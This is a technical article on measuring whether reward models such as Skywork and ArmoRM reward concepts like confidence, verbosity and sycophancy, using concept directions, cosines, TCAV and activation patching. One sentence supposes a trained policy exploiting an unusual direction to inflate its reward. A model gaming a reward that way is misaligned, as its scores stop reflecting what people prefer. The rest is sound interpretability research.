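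Nadaf's library also measures how a concept direction affects the reward with the normalisation layer in place. It adds several multiples of the direction to an activation, records how the reward changes, and fits a line, whose steepness is the dose-response slope. With a purely linear head, the slope would equal $\lVert w \rVert$ times the cosine, or 1.79 in the toy network. For the six concepts that Nadaf tested on Skywork, the slope was always between 2.8 and 3 times the cosine. Leaving out the normalisation layer therefore made little difference to how those concepts compared. The slope was also not independent evidence, because at the last layer it was roughly a constant multiple of the cosine.

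### Different directions, similar scores

Two reward directions can have a low cosine similarity and still score responses in much the same way. Eldagla and colleagues kept Skywork's activations fixed and fitted new weights to the choices people made in two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. They call the result a population direction, which plays the same role as $w$ but reflects the collective preferences of the people in the dataset.

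The stability of the reward direction was tested by dividing 941 Community Alignment users into two groups and fitting a direction to each. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.372, but their scores on held-out comparisons had a correlation of 0.924. The first group's direction predicted the second group's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the second group's own direction. Random variation in training doesn't explain the low cosine, because ten converged fits to the same data from different starting points had an average cosine of 0.9999.

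The contrast was sharper when they compared the population directions with Skywork's own reward head:

| Comparison | Cosine | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the Community Alignment users | 0.372 | 0.924 |
| Community Alignment direction and Skywork's head | 0.055 | 0.749 |
| PRISM direction and Skywork's head | 0.012 | 0.630 |
| PRISM direction and Community Alignment direction | 0.033 | 0.610 |

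A cosine of 0.012 is no more than two random directions would typically have. Eldagla and colleagues then removed the part of the PRISM direction that lay along Skywork's head, which made the two exactly perpendicular. The scores still correlated at 0.553. On Community Alignment, the same operation reduced the correlation to 0.078, so the remaining correlation depends heavily on the data.

The likely reason is that responses vary much more along some directions than others. Rescaling is not the explanation, because all these directions use the same coordinates. Suppose the first of two numbers varies between responses with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.5. The weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.96 because the first number dominates both. The cosine depends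 more on the second number because its weights are larger, even though that number hardly varies.

The two directions are still not interchangeable, because they can give similar scores on ordinary responses but different scores on the unusual responses that training may produce. If a policy found a way to raise the second number by 10, one score would rise by 30 and the other would fall by 30. The direction that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to PRISM was also a poor substitute on Community Alignment, where it predicted 59.8% of choices, against 70.5% for the direction fitted to that dataset.

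For a concept direction, a cosine of zero with the reward direction still means an average reward gap of zero on the pairs in question, by the reward-gap identity and apart from the effects of normalisation. But a small cosine doesn't guarantee a small gap.

One way to allow for the uneven variation is to divide the mean gap by the standard deviation of scores across ordinary responses. This standardised gap has no units, doesn't depend on the coordinates, and requires only scores. Dividing it by the largest standardised gap that any choice of weights could produce gives a number between −1 and 1 again:

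$$\frac{w \cdot \bar\delta}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}\;\sqrt{\bar\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bar\delta}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The weights that produce the largest gap are those of the ideal linear classifier from the previous section, $\Sigma^{-1}\bar\delta$. If the three numbers in the toy network vary independently with standard deviations of 10, 0.5 and 1, the standardised gap for confidence is 0.39, the largest possible gap is 2.01, and the ratio is 0.19. Doubling the first coordinate doesn't change it.

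This ratio is the cosine after whitening, which changes the coordinates so that activations vary equally in every direction. Cain suggests whitening as one way to choose coordinates. It requires estimating a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which takes many more responses than estimating the concept direction. Whitening is also still a choice, and Yao and colleagues cite an argument that it can make directions look nearly perpendicular.

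### Which layer to use

The comparison with $w$ is most direct at the last layer. To see how the preference develops in earlier layers, Nadaf multiplied the activation after each layer by $w$ and tracked the gap between a preferred and a rejected response. In Skywork, the gap first reached half its final size at 0.90 to 0.93 of the network's depth on average, or around layer 29 of 32. This held for pairs testing helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In ArmoRM it happened earlier, at 0.64 to 0.78 of the depth, and varied much more from pair to pair.

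Activations tend to grow as they pass through a network, so a late rise could partly reflect their size. However, Nadaf reports that normalising at every layer made little difference to the depths.

Little of the preference lies along $w$ in the middle of Skywork, so a low cosine between $w$ and a concept direction from there would not show that the concept earns no reward. Later layers could still convert the concept into movement along $w$. Activations at different layers have the same number of entries, but an entry need not have the same role at each layer. Yao and colleagues criticise the common practice of moving a direction from one layer to another without saying how the two spaces correspond.

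For an earlier layer, a researcher can replace $w$ with the gradient of the reward, the direction in which a small change to that layer's activation would raise the reward fastest. Unlike $w$, the gradient generally differs from response to response.

### An earlier method: TCAV

Researchers were already using gradients in this way for image classifiers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras, they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trained a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The classifier's weights gave the concept vector. For each zebra picture $x$, they calculated how fast the network's zebra score would rise if its activation moved along that vector:

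$$S(x) = \nabla s\big(h_\ell(x)\big) \cdot v$$

Here $s$ is the score as a function of the activation at layer $\ell$, and $\nabla$ is the gradient. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive.

Reward alignment is a special case of this calculation. With a linear head on the last activation, the gradient is $w$ for every response, so $S$ is always $\lVert w \rVert$ times the cosine. The fraction of positive values is then either 0 or 1, however weak the effect, so the size of $S$ is more useful than its sign. At earlier layers, $S$ varies between responses, and the fraction shows whether the concept raises the reward on most of them or only some.

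Counting signs has drawbacks there too, because it ignores the size of the effect and is unstable for concepts whose effect is close to zero (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026). More examples make the concept vector more precise, but a tiny error can still reverse the sign, so the score may never settle. *α-TCAV* replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth function that gives a value near one half when $S$ is near zero. The paper also lists the difference between two averages as an established alternative to the classifier, so the recipe for concept directions belongs to the same family of methods.

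Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues trained the concept vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures. They kept a concept only if its TCAV scores differed significantly from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version of this test that compares the concept's scores with those of vectors built entirely from random sets, and accepts the concept only if the difference is significant at the 1% level.

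### What counts as a high cosine?

The simplest baseline is a random direction. Eldagla and colleagues used 10,000 of them as their baseline for named concepts. The squares of a random direction's cosines with $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the average square is $1/d$ and the standard deviation of a single cosine is $1/\sqrt{d}$. For directions with 4,096 numbers, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, and only one random direction in twenty would have a cosine above 0.031 or below −0.031. In the three-number toy network, about 40% of random directions would have a cosine of at least 0.596 or at most −0.596.

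This test is lenient because a random direction spreads its length evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, whereas differences between real texts are concentrated in far fewer. The reward head learned its weights from such differences, so it may well have a sizeable component in the same region. If both directions effectively lay within 50 dimensions, the cosine between them would have a standard deviation of 0.14 by chance alone, instead of 0.016. The eleven concept directions that Eldagla and colleagues built do cluster in this way, amounting to about 3.5 independent directions by a standard measure.

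Almost any direction built from text may pass the lenient test. All six of Nadaf's concepts on Skywork, including both confidence and hedging, were more than fifteen standard deviations above zero. Passing shows that an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to have the same cosine, but it doesn't show that the named feature is responsible.

A stricter comparison adapts the random concepts used in TCAV. A researcher can take pairs of ordinary responses to the same prompts, randomly label one response in each pair as the positive, and build a direction with the usual method. Repeating this several hundred times, with the same number of pairs as the real concept, shows how large a cosine with the reward direction the method produces when there is no concept to find. A similar test randomly swaps the positive and negative responses within the concept's own pairs, which preserves their style and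 subject matter. This test needs a reasonable number of pairs, since three pairs allow only eight arrangements.

Eldagla and colleagues applied this idea to the population direction by reversing each recorded choice with a probability of one half and fitting again. The new direction had a cosine of 0.004 with the original on PRISM and −0.011 on Community Alignment, and it predicted choices no better than guessing. None of the named concepts then exceeded the random-direction baseline. This supports the fitting procedure, but it doesn't test whether the concept directions represent what their names suggest. Testing that would require directions for irrelevant features, with pairs from the same author and in the same format.

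### Reward models without a single direction

This comparison assumes that one list of weights produces the score. ArmoRM, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), has 19 such lists, each of which predicts a separate rating, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety, code readability or verbosity. A small gating network takes the activation at the end of the prompt as input and outputs 19 proportions that set how much each rating counts. The proportions are never negative and add up to 1. Because they depend on the prompt, safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a maths problem.

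Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one. They chose the multiples so that the adjusted ratings had no correlation with the verbosity rating on a reference dataset. If $w_i$ are the weights for rating $i$, $g_i(x)$ is its proportion for prompt $x$, and $\lambda_i$ is the multiple, the score's effective direction is

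$$w(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(w_i - \lambda_i\, w_{\text{verbosity}}\big)$$

This direction is the same for every response to a given prompt but changes between prompts. Within a contrastive pair, the score gap is still $w(x_p) \cdot \delta_p$. But there is no single $w$ to multiply by the average difference, so the reward-gap identity does not hold for the whole set of pairs.

Nadaf's library uses the plain average of the 19 sets of weights as an approximation, which can hide differences between prompts. Suppose there are two ratings, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the concept direction is (1, 0). The reward alignment is 0.99 for a prompt where the gating network gives the first rating 90% of the weight, but 0.11 for a prompt where it gives that rating 10%. The plain average gives 0.71 for both prompts.

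The plain average also omits the verbosity correction, so it is particularly unsuitable for testing whether ArmoRM rewards wordiness. Nadaf's measurements show that the approximation is somewhat inaccurate. The ratio of dose-response slope to cosine was nearly constant on Skywork but varied by more than a factor of two across the six concepts on ArmoRM. A researcher can avoid the problem by calculating $w(x)$ separately for each prompt, or by comparing the concept direction with each of the 19 sets of weights, which the library also provides.

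A language-model judge that writes its verdict has no reward head. If the verdict is a single token, such as "A" or "B", the difference between the output weights for those two tokens can stand in for $w$ at the position just before the verdict. If the judge first writes out its reasons, a confident tone in the response could change those reasons, and through them the verdict, without appearing along that direction before the judge starts writing. Comparing verdicts on altered responses is more reliable in that case. It is also the only test that outsiders can run on private reward models, because they can't read the activations or weights.

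## What has been measured in real reward models?

Two studies have compared named concept directions with the reward head of a working reward model. Nadaf published results for six concepts in April 2026, using Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM. Eldagla and colleagues later measured eleven concepts on the same Skywork model. Of the seventeen cosines between a concept direction and the Skywork reward head, sixteen had absolute values between about 0.25 and 0.5, far larger than expected for a random direction. The causal evidence is more limited, because the main test so far, adding a direction to the final activation, mostly gives the same information as the cosine.

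### Six concepts on two models

Nadaf used the pairs that come with the library and read the activations after the last layer. The reward alignments were:

| Concept | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 0.074 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | −0.052 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.080 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.047 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.062 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.080 |

On Skywork, agreement and verbosity have higher values than helpfulness, the one quality in the list that a reward model clearly should reward. This evidence is too weak to show that Skywork prefers wordy, agreeable answers to useful ones, because the highest and lowest values differ by only 0.095, and the paper gives neither a margin of error nor the number of pairs used for each direction. Confidence and hedging also both have positive values, although they are near opposites in ordinary language. The next section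 discusses this puzzle.

On ArmoRM, no concept's cosine with the plain average of the model's 19 sets of weights exceeds 0.080, and Nadaf concludes that the reward doesn't align cleanly with any single concept. But averaging can hide a concept's strong alignment with one set. If the 19 sets were perpendicular vectors of equal length, a concept with a cosine of 0.4 with one set and 0 with the rest would have a cosine of only 0.09 with the average.

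### Eleven concepts on Skywork

Eldagla and colleagues used their 550 pairs written by Claude to compare each concept with Skywork's reward head and with the population direction. For this comparison, the population direction was fitted to the choices of 941 people in Community Alignment.

| Concept | Skywork's reward head | Population direction |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.49 | +0.065 |
| Factuality | +0.46 | +0.035 |
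| Values | +0.44 | +0.030 |
| Safety | +0.42 | +0.030 |
| Diversity | +0.41 | +0.060 |
| Formatting | +0.36 | +0.053 |
| Confidence | +0.25 | +0.077 |
| Fluency | −0.04 | +0.062 |
| Creativity | −0.38 | −0.022 |
| Repetition | −0.39 | −0.041 |
| Sycophancy | −0.40 | −0.032 |

All eleven alignments with Skywork's head passed the test against random directions, though fluency passed only narrowly. The concepts overlap, so these are not eleven separate findings. Five "quality" concepts, including safety, values and diversity, amount to only about 1.5 independent directions. The high alignments at the top of the table are therefore closer to one result than to five, and they may show little more than that Skywork scores Claude's good answers higher than its bad ones.

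Nadaf found a similar overlap with pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. On Skywork, the average differences for four types of pair (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity) had cosines of 0.53 to 0.92 with one another. At the last layer, better responses seem to differ from worse ones in much the same way, whatever made them better. Reward-model training should produce this, since it pushes the activations of chosen responses along $w$. A concept direction can therefore have a sizeable reward alignment simply because its positive examples are better answers.

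Among the surface features, formatting has the highest alignment, at 0.36. The cosine doesn't show whether Skywork rewards headings and bullet points for their own sake or because they made Claude's answers easier to follow. Similarly, creativity's value of −0.38 could mean that Skywork penalises originality or that the creative versions answered the question less directly.

The two studies share only two concept names, confidence and helpfulness. Confidence had nearly the same alignment in both (0.26 and 0.25), even though different people prepared the pairs. Alignment for helpfulness differed more, at 0.29 in the first study and 0.49 in the second. Part of that gap could come from the small number of pairs in the first study, because noise shrinks the cosine, or from different ideas of what a helpful answer looks like.

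Agreement has an alignment of 0.34 and sycophancy one of −0.40 on the same head. Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards agreement on substance and penalises flattery. This would require the network to represent the two differently, and *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that language models do. It compared mean-difference directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. The two agreement directions were almost identical in early layers (cosine about 0.99), but their cosine fell below 0.2 in the middle layers. Praise was nearly perpendicular to both at every depth. The same pattern appeared across several datasets and model families.

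Results from reward models give this explanation weaker support. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the final activations of five reward models to distinguish agreement with a user's correct claim from agreement with an incorrect one. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. None of the five was the Skywork model in question, so the explanation may still be right. But the two sets of pairs could also have produced opposite signs because they differed in accuracy or tone.

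### How large is an alignment of 0.4?

Eldagla and colleagues provide a more useful standard for the cosine in a real network than its theoretical maximum of 1. For each of two preference datasets, they computed the average difference in activation between preferred and rejected responses. This is the usual way to compute a concept direction, but with people's choices in place of a named feature. The resulting direction's cosine with Skywork's head was 0.428 on PRISM and 0.451 on Community Alignment.

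This average difference also predicted which response people would choose about as well as the head did. On held-out pairs, its accuracy was 59.1% on PRISM, against 59.0% for the head, and 63.8% on Community Alignment, against 63.6%. Yet its cosine with the head was only 0.43 to 0.45, even though it captures everything that distinguished preferred responses on average.

By this measure, the alignments for surface features are substantial. The alignment for formatting is about four-fifths of the preferred-minus-rejected value, and the one for confidence is a little over half. The comparison is rough because Claude wrote the surface-feature pairs to contrast one feature sharply, whereas ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways at once. It also covers only angles, not how much each feature changes the score.

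The population direction gives a different ranking, with confidence first at 0.077 and helpfulness next at 0.065. All the numbers are small, and sycophancy, safety, values and creativity did not pass the test against random directions. Length is unlikely to explain the results for the other concepts, since choosing the response with more words predicted people's choices in only 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs.

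When Eldagla and colleagues removed the population direction's slight overlap with Skywork's head, its alignment with confidence fell from 0.077 to 0.070, and its alignment with every other concept stayed above half its original value. These figures don't support their claim that the overlap accounts for most of the direction's concept alignment. At least some of the association between confidence and reward may therefore come from what people choose rather than from an error peculiar to Skywork.

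### Score tests on five other reward models

Fein and colleagues built directions for length and uncertainty in five reward models but did not report their cosines with the reward head. Their score tests still give an idea of the cosines' signs, because a reward alignment has the same sign as the mean score gap on the same pairs. The table's two accuracy columns show how often each model scored a correct maths solution above an incorrect one. The last column shows the average drop in accuracy across four question sets when the correct answer began with a hedge.

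| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Fall from hedging (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 |

Every model penalised hedging, but the effect of verbosity varied. The four newer models were less likely to prefer the correct solution when it was verbose. DeBERTa, the oldest, did no better than chance on concise solutions but chose the correct solution 84% of the time when it was much longer than the alternative, so the model was probably responding to length.

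The first model in the table is a successor to the Skywork model that Nadaf examined and has the same base language model. It penalised both verbosity and hedging, but both had positive alignments on the earlier version. Skywork's developers may have changed what the model rewards, or the two sets of pairs may represent different things under the same names. Running both sets on both models would show which explanation is right.

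The sign of the length effect can depend on the comparison, even within one model. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based successor's scores rose with length (rank correlation 0.27), but padding a correct maths solution made it less likely to win. A longer response to an ordinary prompt may contain more useful material, whereas padding the solution added words without changing the answer.

### The dose-response test

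Nadaf measured the dose-response slopes by adding −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 units of each concept direction to the activation at the last token. The slopes are in points of reward per unit.

| Concept | Skywork slope | Slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.0034 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.0032 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.0079 | 0.099 |
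| Formality | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.0040 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.0063 | 0.102 |
| Hedging | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.0063 | 0.079 |

On Skywork the points fell almost exactly on straight lines. Nadaf takes this, for agreement, as a strong sign that the network represents the concept as a linear direction. But at the last layer almost any direction would produce a straight line, because only the normalisation step and the linear head remain. For small additions, the slope there is

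$$\frac{\lVert \gamma \odot w \rVert}{\rho(h)}\,\cos(v,\ \gamma \odot w)\;-\;(r-b)\,\frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

The factor in front of the cosine doesn't depend on the concept. The second term arises because adding $v$ can make the activation longer, which increases the divisor in the normalisation step. This term is usually tiny. If the activation had a length of 100, the score were 10 points above $b$, and the concept direction had a cosine of 0.2 with the activation, it would be 0.02.

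This explains why the ratios on Skywork all lie between 2.82 and 2.95. A random direction with a cosine of 0.016 would also give a straight line, with a slope of about 0.05. The experiment therefore confirms little more than that the final step converts activation to reward as expected, at about 2.9 points of reward per unit of activation.

The ArmoRM slopes are about 1% as large as Skywork's, but most of that difference comes from the scale of the scores. Across the four types of RewardBench pair, the average gap between preferred and rejected responses was about 6.4 points on Skywork and 0.06 on ArmoRM. A one-unit step therefore changed the score by 11% to 16% of a typical gap on Skywork and 5% to 13% on ArmoRM.

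The step size is also arbitrary. A more meaningful step would be the separability, which is how far the pairs move the activation on average. Multiplying that distance by the slope gives approximately the mean score gap. The paper does not list the separabilities, so one unit of verbosity could correspond to a few extra words or to more padding than any real response contains.

### Adding the direction at an earlier layer

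The same experiment would be more informative in the middle of the network, where later layers still process the change. For example, a toy network might have two numbers per activation and use the second as the final score. If the first number exceeds 1, a later layer adds the excess to the second. An activation of (2, 0) then becomes (2, 1) and scores 1. If a researcher adds 1 to the first number before that layer, the activation changes to (3, 0), which the layer turns into (3, 2), and the score is 2.

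The added step is perpendicular to the reward direction, so its cosine with $w$ is zero, but it raises the score by 1. Starting from (0, 0), one unit has no effect and two units raise the score by 1. A dose-response curve from an earlier layer can therefore bend, and it can differ from one response to another. The bend and the differences would both help show how the network turns a concept into reward.

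To run this test on Skywork, a researcher could build a confidence direction from activations at layer 16, add it back at that layer, and compare the result with random directions of the same length. A clear rise in score would be evidence that later layers convert the direction into reward. If the score did not rise, even though confident responses scored higher in the original pairs, confidence would have to affect the score in another way. Later layers might take information about confidence from earlier tokens in the response, so the researcher should also try adding the direction at every token of the response, not just the last.

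The published slopes are very nearly proportional to the final-layer cosines, so they almost certainly come from the last layer, which is the library's default.

### Contributions and swaps

Nadaf also tried to find which parts of the network produce the reward. Each of Skywork's 32 layers has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Multiplying what each of these components adds to the activation by $w$ gives its contribution to the score. In every test on either model, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs.

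A large contribution doesn't prove that the score depends on a component. To test for dependence, Nadaf ran the network on a preferred response, replaced one component's output with its output for the rejected response, and recorded how much the score changed. Doing this for all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair, compared with ten seconds for computing the contributions, so the experiment covered only one pair for each of three types. If contributions predicted the effects of swaps, the rankings of components by contribution and by swap effect would have a strong positive correlation.

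| Pair | Skywork rank correlation | ArmoRM rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Three pairs per model are too few to establish a typical value, and the value also depends on whether the correlation uses ranks or sizes. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the correlation using sizes was +0.42.

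On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but swapping late MLPs had almost no effect. Swapping the MLPs in the first two layers had the largest effects, at 30.3 and 11.5 points. Nadaf's explanation is that other paths can compensate for the loss of a late MLP, but later layers can't repair damage to the early ones.

Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because no later component can compensate for it. Its output at the last token goes straight to the normalisation step and the head. If it adds 5.60 points more to the preferred response than to the rejected one, replacing it at that token should lower the score by roughly 5.60 points.

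A likelier explanation is the way the library copies activations. It matches the two texts position by position, up to the length of the shorter one. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original activation, and changes to other tokens in the last MLP can't reach the score. If it is shorter, its last token receives an activation from partway through the rejected response. But swaps in early layers can affect the score through every token they change. The copying method could therefore produce large effects in early layers and small ones in late layers, regardless of what the network had learned.

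The distinction between a contribution and the effect of an intervention is still sound, but this experiment is weak evidence of how far the two diverge in reward models. The experiment concerns which earlier computations are responsible for the score gap at the last layer. The link between that gap and a concept direction is arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't cast doubt on it.

### Activations the network never reaches

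The 30-point effect of swapping the first MLP is nearly five times the average helpfulness gap of 6.4 points on Skywork. The swap combined the words of one response with first-layer outputs for the words of another. No real text would produce that combination, so some of the effect may come from the mismatch itself.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common kinds of intervention and found that all three produced activations that differed from the network's natural ones by more than natural activations differ among themselves. One of the three was mean-difference patching, which shifts an activation by the average difference between two groups, much as the dose-response test does.

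They also built a small network in which such a shift gives a misleading result. It takes four numbers and assigns them to class A or class B. The natural inputs in class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and in class B they are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The mean difference from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the total is positive. The totals for the four natural inputs are 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the unit is inactive for all of them.

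Adding the mean difference to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The total is now 0.5, so the unit becomes active, and it alone changes the decision to A. An experimenter who saw the expected change might conclude that adding the direction acts through the mechanism the network normally uses to distinguish the classes, but the network never uses this unit on natural inputs. In an extended version of the example, the same addition produces class A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others, so a test on a few prompts can also miss side effects.

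Unnatural activations don't affect the output if later layers ignore the unnatural part. The final-layer dose-response test avoids this danger because there are no later units that could become active, which is also why it reveals so little. Testing at an earlier layer is more informative, but unnatural activations are more likely to distort the result. Keeping the dose no larger than the separability would reduce the risk, as would checking that the altered activations resemble those of real responses that have the feature.

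Nadaf's library includes such a check for swaps. It measures how far an altered activation lies from the average of natural ones, allowing for how much they vary in each direction, and flags any distance above 2. If the check works as the paper describes, this threshold is far too low. An ordinary activation made up of 4,096 normally distributed numbers has a distance of about 64, the square root of 4,096, so the check would flag almost everything. Researchers could set a better threshold by measuring the distances of unaltered responses that they had not used to calculate the average.

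The library then labels a flagged swap harmful if it changes the score by at least 10% of the original gap. But a component that really matters would also have a large effect, so this rule can't separate real effects from artefacts. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for separating them either, because whether an unnatural activation matters depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

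## How much do the results depend on the response pairs?

A concept direction can depend heavily on which language model writes the response pairs. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models identical instructions for six concepts and built a direction for each concept from each model's pairs. The two directions for creativity were nearly the same, but the two for repetition pointed in partly opposite ways. Each model's pairs were consistent with one another, so the difference can't be explained by too few pairs, and a researcher who used only one of the models would have had no sign of it.

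### Two writers with the same instructions

The two models were probably Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the paper's two concept libraries. To measure how much the directions varied by chance, Eldagla and colleagues split each model's pairs for a concept in half and built a direction from each half. The cosine between those two directions is the split-half reliability.

| Concept | Cosine between the two writers | Split-half reliability, each writer | Expected cosine if the writers were interchangeable |
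|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.953 | 0.961 / 0.981 | 0.99 |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 0.990 / 0.981 | 0.99 |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 0.956 / 0.986 | 0.99 |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 0.971 / 0.942 | 0.98 |
| Confidence | 0.758 | 0.972 / 0.952 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | −0.248 | 0.850 / 0.945 | 0.94 |

The last column is calculated from the split-half figures and does not appear in the paper. Doubling the number of pairs halves the squared length of the noise in the average, so if two halves have a cosine of $r$, two full sets from the same writer should have a cosine of about $2r/(1+r)$. If two writers were interchangeable, the expected cosine between their directions would be the geometric mean of their two values from this formula. For the confidence feature, this gives an expected angle of about 11 degrees, but the actual angle was 41 degrees.

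The mean cosine between writers was only 0.667. Repetition accounts for much of the shortfall, since the other five concepts average 0.85.

High split-half reliability shows that the peculiarities of individual pairs have mostly averaged out. It can't reveal anything that a writer changes in every pair along with the named feature, because both halves contain that change. It also can't show whether two writers understood the feature in the same way. Eldagla and colleagues inspected both sets of repetition pairs and judged them correct, but one writer might repeat a sentence word for word while another restates the point in new words, and a reward model could represent these differently.

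Disagreement between writers limits what one set of pairs can show about reward. If two directions have a cosine of $c$, and the first has a reward alignment of $a$, the reward alignment of the second must lie between

$$ca - \sqrt{(1-c^2)(1-a^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad ca + \sqrt{(1-c^2)(1-a^2)}$$

The first library's confidence direction had an alignment of 0.25 with Skywork's reward head, so the alignment of the second writer's direction could be anywhere from −0.44 to 0.82. Of the six concepts, only creativity is certain to keep the sign of its alignment. These are worst cases, which would occur only if the whole disagreement between the writers lay along the reward direction.

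In practice, the reward alignment may vary less than the direction itself. Nadaf's confidence pairs and Claude's gave almost the same value on Skywork, though that is only one concept. Eldagla and colleagues compared the second writer's directions with the population direction, which represents the choices people made in the preference data. The concepts stayed in the same order, but diversity no longer passed the test against random directions.

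They recommend that researchers either use one writer throughout and name it, or average the directions from several writers. Using one writer makes results comparable but not more accurate. Averaging reduces habits peculiar to one writer, but not habits that language models share. Averaging also makes little sense when the directions conflict. The average of the two repetition directions would have a cosine of only 0.61 with each, so it would represent neither set of pairs well. Reporting every writer's reward alignment alongside the average would reveal such conflicts.

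### The same pattern in language models

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, tested this on a much larger scale, in language models instead of reward models. Two models wrote over two million short stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. Depending on the network studied, the median cosine was 0.994 to 0.995 between directions from two halves of the stories, but only 0.865 to 0.873 between directions from the two writers' stories. Yet a direction built from one writer's stories classified the other's almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998.

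Good classification is weak evidence that a direction is right. With only eight stories on each side, directions already classified new stories well (AUROC 0.81 to 0.93), but the cosine between two such directions was only 0.39 to 0.47. Many directions can separate the same two groups, and each can have a different cosine with the reward direction.

The prompt format around a response also affects the direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built directions for 36 behaviours from the same examples under seven prompt formats. Directions for the same behaviour had cosines of 0.07 to 0.86 across formats, whereas resampling 200 or more examples within one format gave cosines above 0.99. All seven formats steered the model about equally well on average. A longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering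 Vectors in Language Models* (2026), suggests that the formats give different linear approximations to the same nonlinear behaviour. If so, none of the directions is wrong, but any angle a researcher reports still depends on the format.

The directions for some surface features are especially sensitive to format. When Scherbakov and colleagues changed the text around their stories, the directions for verbosity and calibrated certainty were among those that shifted most, while those for comforting versus tormenting and formality versus casualness were among the most stable. A researcher studying verbosity should therefore present the pairs in the chat format that the reward model was trained on.

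Directions that depend on who wrote the pairs can still be useful. Fein and colleagues report that directions built from synthetic pairs carried over to other datasets, where removing them reduced the targeted biases. A direction can be accurate enough to correct a bias but too imprecise to measure how strongly the model rewards the feature.

### Why confidence and hedging both looked rewarded

If hedging is the opposite of confidence, its reward alignment should have the opposite sign. In Nadaf's results for Skywork, confidence had an alignment of 0.261 and hedging 0.245. A little algebra shows where these values come from. Call the two directions $v_c$ and $v_h$, and write them as

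$$v_c = s + d, \qquad v_h = s - d$$

where $s$ is half their sum and $d$ is half their difference. The component of $s$ along the reward direction is the average of the two alignments, 0.253. The component of $d$ is half the gap between them, 0.008. Almost all of the apparent reward for both concepts therefore comes from what their directions have in common, and almost none from what distinguishes confidence from hedging.

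The most likely common factor is better writing. Someone writing good examples of confident and carefully hedged answers may make both fuller and more polished than the negatives paired with them. Nadaf's paper doesn't print the pairs, so this is a conjecture. Confidence and hedging may also not be opposites in these pairs, since an answer can commit to its main point and still mention a real uncertainty, and Skywork could reward both.

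Nadaf's library also includes direct score tests, which compare two versions of an answer with the same content. They report Cohen's $d$, the average score difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. In these tests, Skywork scored confident answers lower than hedged ones ($d$ = −2.08) and scored versions three to four times as long lower than the shorter ones ($d$ = −1.13), although the directions for confidence and verbosity had positive alignments.

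A last-layer reward alignment and the average score gap on the same pairs normally have the same sign, so most of the conflict must come from using different pairs. The direct tests used only two pairs for confidence and three for length, which is too few to show which sign is right. With two pairs, a result as strong as the one for confidence would occur by chance at least one time in five.

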